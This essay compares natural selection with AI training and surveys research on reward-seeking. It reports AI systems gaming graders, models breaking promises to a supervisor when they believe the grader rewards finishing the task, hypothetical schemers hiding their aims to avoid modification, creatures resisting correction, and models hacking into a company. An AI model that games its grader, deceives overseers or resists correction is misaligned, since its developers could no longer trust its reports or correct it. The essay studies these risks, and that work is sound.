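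Sotala is optimistic because developers can reward the same thing throughout training. Natural selection can reverse direction, as when it favoured bacteria that made a toxin and then bacteria that didn't. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo faced no such reversal, because its training always rewarded winning. Selection also gave people many desires that compete with the desire for children, while developers could train an AI for one goal from the start.

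The reader who mentioned smallpox answered that winning tactics in Go also change as opponents improve. The reader also doubted that AlphaGo has a general desire to win, and guessed that it has separate habits that suit various positions. Sotala agreed, but pointed out that training had pushed all those habits in the same direction.

If every door in training is red, a system rewarded for reaching doors could learn to go for red things instead, even if the reward never changes, because training equally favours every objective that fits the data. Another commenter argued that natural selection could not do better, because selecting for fitness in a given place is the same as selecting for whatever produces fitness there. Unlike natural selection, developers can notice the problem and add blue doors to the training data.

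### Inspecting and correcting

Developers can also test a system in thousands of situations, including ones meant to tempt it. They can look inside the network for signs of its goals, and retrain it if they don't like what they find.

Another advantage is that they can use concepts the system already has. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection couldn't attach a desire to it. One reader of Byrnes's essay points out that language models have learned from millions of anecdotes about how people felt, and from judges' decisions and philosophy books. They therefore have a far more detailed concept of what people want than our ancestors had of fitness. Training may be able to turn that concept into a motive, but a system can understand a goal without having it, just as many biologists understand inclusive fitness without wanting to maximise their own.

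Some optimists add that it is easier to know what one wants than how to get it. For example, Byrnes, who summarises their case, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes anyone making one. People could similarly give an AI preferences about things nobody can do yet. Byrnes worries that those preferences might not survive once the AI had worked through many rounds of new ideas and inventions.

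Developers can't safely test whether a system would take over by giving it the power to do so. One commenter compares cautious testing to giving a rebellious general one battalion at a time. A general with one battalion will behave well whatever he wants, because he can't win. Developers could instead stage a convincing fake opportunity, but a very capable system might recognise that it was fake. The reader who praised language models' knowledge of people replied that abilities grow fairly gradually, so developers can learn from each generation before they build the next. That helps with problems that appear gradually, but the general's good behaviour with one, two or three battalions is weak evidence of what he will do with the whole army.

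### A designer called Ev

If people depart from fitness only because selection is blind, the human case is weak evidence about developers, who have foresight. Byrnes tests this explanation with a story about a demigod called Ev, who deliberately designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each person to have roughly the highest inclusive fitness possible, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them brains that learn and innate rewards, such as pain to keep them from injury and a liking for sweet food when they are hungry. She tries out her design in Africa, makes some adjustments, and is satisfied with the results, so she leaves the humans alone until 2025.

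When she comes back, people care about the position of Jupiter and the details of their tattoos. They explore imaginary worlds on a screen to satisfy the curiosity she gave them. Some have altered her design by taking Ozempic because they don't like their appetite, or hormones because they don't want to be fertile. She had seen people use drugs and simple contraceptives during her tests, but she never expected any of this.

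Some of Ev's trouble comes from poor planning. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky suggests that a human engineer who made fitness the explicit goal would have avoided the obvious problem of condoms. Unlike natural selection, Ev has a goal in mind, but she doesn't know how to make people want it. She can choose the rewards, but people's concepts and goals come from what they learn. AI developers have the same difficulty, since they can write the training score but can't write a goal directly into the network. Their advantage over Ev is that they can train on examples of the goal itself.

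More foresight would also have helped. A cleverer Ev might have guessed that people would look for stronger and stronger versions of whatever she made rewarding, as they did with ice cream and video games. But she would still have had to predict what billions of people would invent over a hundred thousand years. Wasps and trees, which Byrnes supposes she also designed, mostly surprised her when something else changed their surroundings, whereas people kept changing their own. Any designer, even one with foresight, would face this problem if its creations could think of things it couldn't.

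Ev's worst mistake was to stay away. If she had visited every ten years, she could have seen each problem while it was small and corrected it. Developers can check and correct their systems regularly, which is probably the best reason to expect them to do better. But correction works only while the creatures accept it. Soares remarks that people would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food, and they would presumably fight Ev too. Developers therefore also have to instil a willingness to be corrected, and they might instead instil a stand-in that holds only under training conditions.

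Deliberate design adds a difficulty that selection doesn't have, because a designer may not have decided exactly what she wants. If people replaced their DNA with XNA, an imaginary substitute that never causes cancer, Ev might be pleased, or she might be horrified because she had wanted copies of their DNA. Her tests had never required her to decide whether she wanted DNA specifically.

Cannell would say that Ev should be delighted with eight billion people. Byrnes replies that she is fictional, so we can give her whatever further wishes we like, and claims only that she would be surprised. She could be surprised without the outcome being a disaster. If she wanted people to raise as many children as they could, the pill would have dismayed her, but she would also have been surprised, and very pleased, to see so few children dying of smallpox.

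## What have experiments on trained models found?

AI researchers can move a trained system to new surroundings in minutes and see how it behaves. In an early experiment, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway, so it had learned a goal that coincided with the rewarded one only during training.

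Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran tests of this kind on a much larger scale, with over 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features strongly influence what agents pursue in unfamiliar environments. Unlike these agents, language models can recognise that they are being scored, and much of the work from 2026 is about what difference that makes.

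### Traits that rise along with the score

Companies usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, an automatic grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better answers more probable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat all the possible pairs of a question $x$ and an answer $a$ as a population. Each pair has a weight, which is its probability after an update divided by its probability before:

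$$\omega = \frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}.$$

This weight plays the part of relative fitness. A pair with a weight of 1.2 has become 20% more common, and the average weight is always 1. If $s$ measures how much of some trait a pair has, and $T$ is the average of $s$, then

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + E(\omega\,\Delta s),$$

which is the Price equation again. The transmission term is zero for any trait that one can read off the answer itself, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

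Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers to a question, and the first and third open with a compliment. An update changes the probabilities to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the weights $\omega$ are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The average of $\omega s$ is (1.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.6, and the average of $s$ was 0.5. Compliments therefore rise from 50% to 60% of answers, even if the grader scores only correctness.

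Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They compare it to an experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He bred silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations some also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

Their first test used an artificial model small enough for them to calculate everything exactly. It had 512 questions with 16 possible answers each. An answer's chance of a reward depended only on its hidden quality. Answers could also have a trait that had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common if it tended to occur with high quality and rarer if it tended to occur with low quality. If no answer had the trait, it couldn't spread, just as leg length can't evolve among wolves whose legs are all the same length.

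The Price equation is true by algebra, so it was bound to fit. A real language model has far too many possible answers to list, so Soubki and colleagues tested whether a sample of answers gives a good estimate. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, and multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question came with a hint that somebody had suggested a particular option. In separate runs the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the grader rewarded correct answers regardless of the hint. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers per question.

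They then gave the models 512 sums, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint pointed to it. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint made almost no difference. In every condition, the estimate from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change.

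The threshold makes sense because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Following a hint that is right half the time doubles its score, while following one that is right a quarter of the time adds nothing. A model that could do the sums would score higher still. But each update only favours the better answers among those the model already gives, so training can get stuck at a local maximum where the model follows the hints.

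Hint-following differs from the foxes' floppy ears because it helped the model answer correctly, whereas nobody thinks floppy ears made a fox tamer. It is a proxy, like the taste for sugar, and it failed once all the hints were wrong.

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features (patterns of internal activity that a separate network picks out) inside a larger model while it trained on school maths problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of this change happened within the first five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy continued to improve afterwards. The estimates again fitted well, with a correlation of 0.98. However, to keep the transmission term at zero, the researchers froze the part of the network they were measuring, which is rarely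 practical in ordinary training.

The equation accounts for past changes but doesn't predict future ones, because the covariance can change with every update. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer shows an unwanted trait. That could reduce hint-following, but only if developers have thought of the trait and have a good way to detect it.

### Different motives with the same score

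A motive can also spread because it is correlated with high scores. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the principle that training strengthens patterns in an AI when the behaviour they lead to gets them selected. Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from another AI model.

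Suppose there are ten tests and one contains a mistake, so that only an incorrect program can pass it. An agent that wants to write the program the user asked for passes nine, while three other agents pass all ten: one that wants to pass tests, one that wants a high reward, and one that wants there to be many paper clips a century from now and expects developers to deploy it only if it scores well. Training strengthens the motives of these three agents equally, since it responds to what they do.

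Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn the highest possible score. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to its selection, such as reward. A schemer wants something that its selection would help to bring about, such as the paper clips. A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives and habits that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour, such as one for passing tests and another for getting high ratings from the model that grades it.

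These motives lead to similar behaviour in ordinary training but can lead to different behaviour in other situations. For example, developers might credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful when the AI knows they will try to remove this tendency before deploying it.

| What the AI wants | Response to the offer | Behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Accepts | Probably follows whatever resembles reward |
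| Influence over what it does once deployed | Declines, to keep its cover | Probably keeps pursuing influence |
| Paper clips in the distant future | Probably declines | Seeks long-term power |
| Many narrow things | Depends on which | Depends on which |

When the scoring is flawed, as with the faulty test, the motives that developers intend are at a disadvantage. Developers can correct the test. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the agent during training that it may do whatever makes the tests pass, so that an agent that simply follows instructions also gets full marks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cites this technique as one reason to think it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

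Training needn't produce the motive that scores best. Language models first learn to imitate a vast amount of human text, and many habits from that stage survive later training. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without picking up certain kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores, because the models never happened to try them. Similarly, a useful mutation can't spread if it never occurs. Developers also test models before releasing them, which makes a reward-seeker that accepts every offer of reward less likely to be released.

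Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their basic causal model omits important mechanisms. It doesn't cover reflection, for instance. An AI that compared its motives and sided with one of them, as Clara did, might act in ways no one would expect from its training scores.

### Varied training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework meant to quantify such arguments by describing which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

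*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from an earlier toy model. Even if reward-seeking starts out less probable, enough extra variety can make it dominant by the end of training.

A simple example shows why variety might have this effect. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and a strategy becomes 1% stronger in every round in which it earns a reward. A trick that works in only one kind of task starts 10,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. If every round uses that kind of task, both strategies grow equally fast, and the trick is still 10,000 times as strong at the end. If developers instead divide the rounds evenly among twenty kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets 50 rounds and becomes 1.6 times as strong. Reward-seeking earns a reward in all 1,000 rounds and becomes about 21,000 times as strong, which puts it slightly ahead of every trick.

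The example assumes that the model can work out what the grader rewards in each kind of task and carries reward-seeking learned in one kind over to the others. A model that could do neither would have to rely on tricks, however varied its training was.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to please the developers. If the model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else, its behaviour can reveal which one it aims to please, as with the father who learns that his hospital gave him the wrong baby. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) put language models in this position by giving them false beliefs.

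They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy read that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of Python code and that users preferred another. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described what graders and users liked, never what AI models did, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate a described model. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

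$$R(\text{grader likes the style, users don't}) - R(\text{users like the style, grader doesn't}),$$

where $R$ is the share of programs in that style. A positive result means that the model sided with the grader. (For most comparisons they used log-odds instead of plain shares, because a share that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

If the prompt had simply stated the grader's preference, which would have been easier, a capable model might not have believed it or might have taken it for a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the users' wishes as a test, and wrote its code the way the users wanted.

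The researchers also had to teach each model about two parties with conflicting preferences. In earlier attempts they had taught models about only one party at a time, and what a model learned about that party changed its beliefs about others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given text saying that European Union law favoured a certain style, and it inferred that the leadership must support the law. With two conflicting parties, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please, at least on short Python tasks.

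Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents instead put users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law in conflict, the results changed little over the run. This suggests that training increased the grader's influence in particular.

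In their most striking experiment, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the opposite. The shares that broke the promise were:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
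|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version's good behaviour in the right-hand column is no more reassuring than its bad behaviour, because it kept or broke its promise depending on what it thought would score well.

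The comparison between the two versions is imperfect. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even without any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a simulated racing boat that spun in circles because this earned points. The boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward to pursue. A model can also seek reward without reward hacking, for example when it could cheat on a coding test but decides not to because a grader would probably notice.

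The two may still reinforce each other. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These measurements show how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but not what it ultimately wants. OpenAI's account of the study notes that a reward-seeker may value the grader's approval for itself or use it to protect another aim, for example by avoiding modification. The paper-clip schemer would also adjust its behaviour to the grader. The results come mainly from coding tasks, where a model has often encountered automatic graders, and it may behave differently in conversation.

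Other evidence also suggests that models think about graders. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 wrote about graders in roughly 30% of their reasoning and aimed about 40% of their final actions at graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of its grader. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from that representation, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

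Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from these experiments. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks that today's models are mostly converging on reward-seeking. He points to an incident in which AI models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Training had surely never rewarded that, so he attributes it to a more general pursuit of high scores. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* argues more cautiously that o3 probably wouldn't seize control of its own reward signal if it could. On this view, its goal is to solve the task, and it has that goal only in certain kinds of coding work. But more training of the same kind might turn capable models into partial fitness-seekers.

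### The result with Olmo 3

The independent researcher vigji tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks with answers that a computer can check.

The failed replication counts against the idea that any language model will become a reward-seeker after reinforcement learning. But a single failure on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the invented documents may have affected it less. Something particular to OpenAI's training may also have produced the effect in o3.

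Olmo's failure to show the effect is unlikely to be simply because it was unaware of testing. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that Olmo 3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation in only about 1% of cases during the first stage of its training, but did so more often in later stages, including RLVR. Of two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in the length of RLVR, the one trained for about three more weeks mentioned evaluation about twice as often. So a model can apparently become more aware of being tested without becoming more inclined to please the grader, though the two studies measured different things and may have used different versions of Olmo.

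### When an agent knows the criterion

Language models are trained on text about graders, rewards and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to work out what the grader will reward and do it. Natural selection could not strengthen a similar tendency to pursue inclusive fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it.

When an agent learns what it is being selected for matters as much as whether it learns it. People have understood inclusive fitness only since 1964, two or three generations ago, so selection has had almost no time to favour anyone who pursued it deliberately. A biologist who learns about inclusive fitness already has other desires, whereas a language model can know about its grader while training is still changing what it pursues.

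Trained models also get far more feedback than a mother gets from births, which are too few to be a good guide. The small model that learned to follow hints received 12,800 scores in one short run, so small samples are a much less severe problem for a trained model.

None of this makes reward-seeking inevitable. The small model followed hints, and a large one may likewise rely on a collection of tricks if its training isn't varied enough to favour anything more general. The Olmo 3 results suggest that even some awareness of the test may not be enough to make a model seek reward. But trained models could go wrong by pursuing the selection criterion itself, which our ancestors could never do.

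Such a model's goal matches what training favours but not what its developers intended, because the score only approximates what they want. A programmer who asks for working software doesn't want the agent to satisfy a faulty test, and OpenAI presumably doesn't want a model that keeps its promises only when it believes a grader rewards honesty.

A system that pursues the criterion may also be harder to correct than one that pursues a proxy. Adding blue doors to the mazes could correct a system that pursued red things, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it could fail with a reward-seeker. The reward-seeker would work out that the grader rewards reaching doors and go straight to the blue ones, and the high score would strengthen its habit of working out what the grader rewards.
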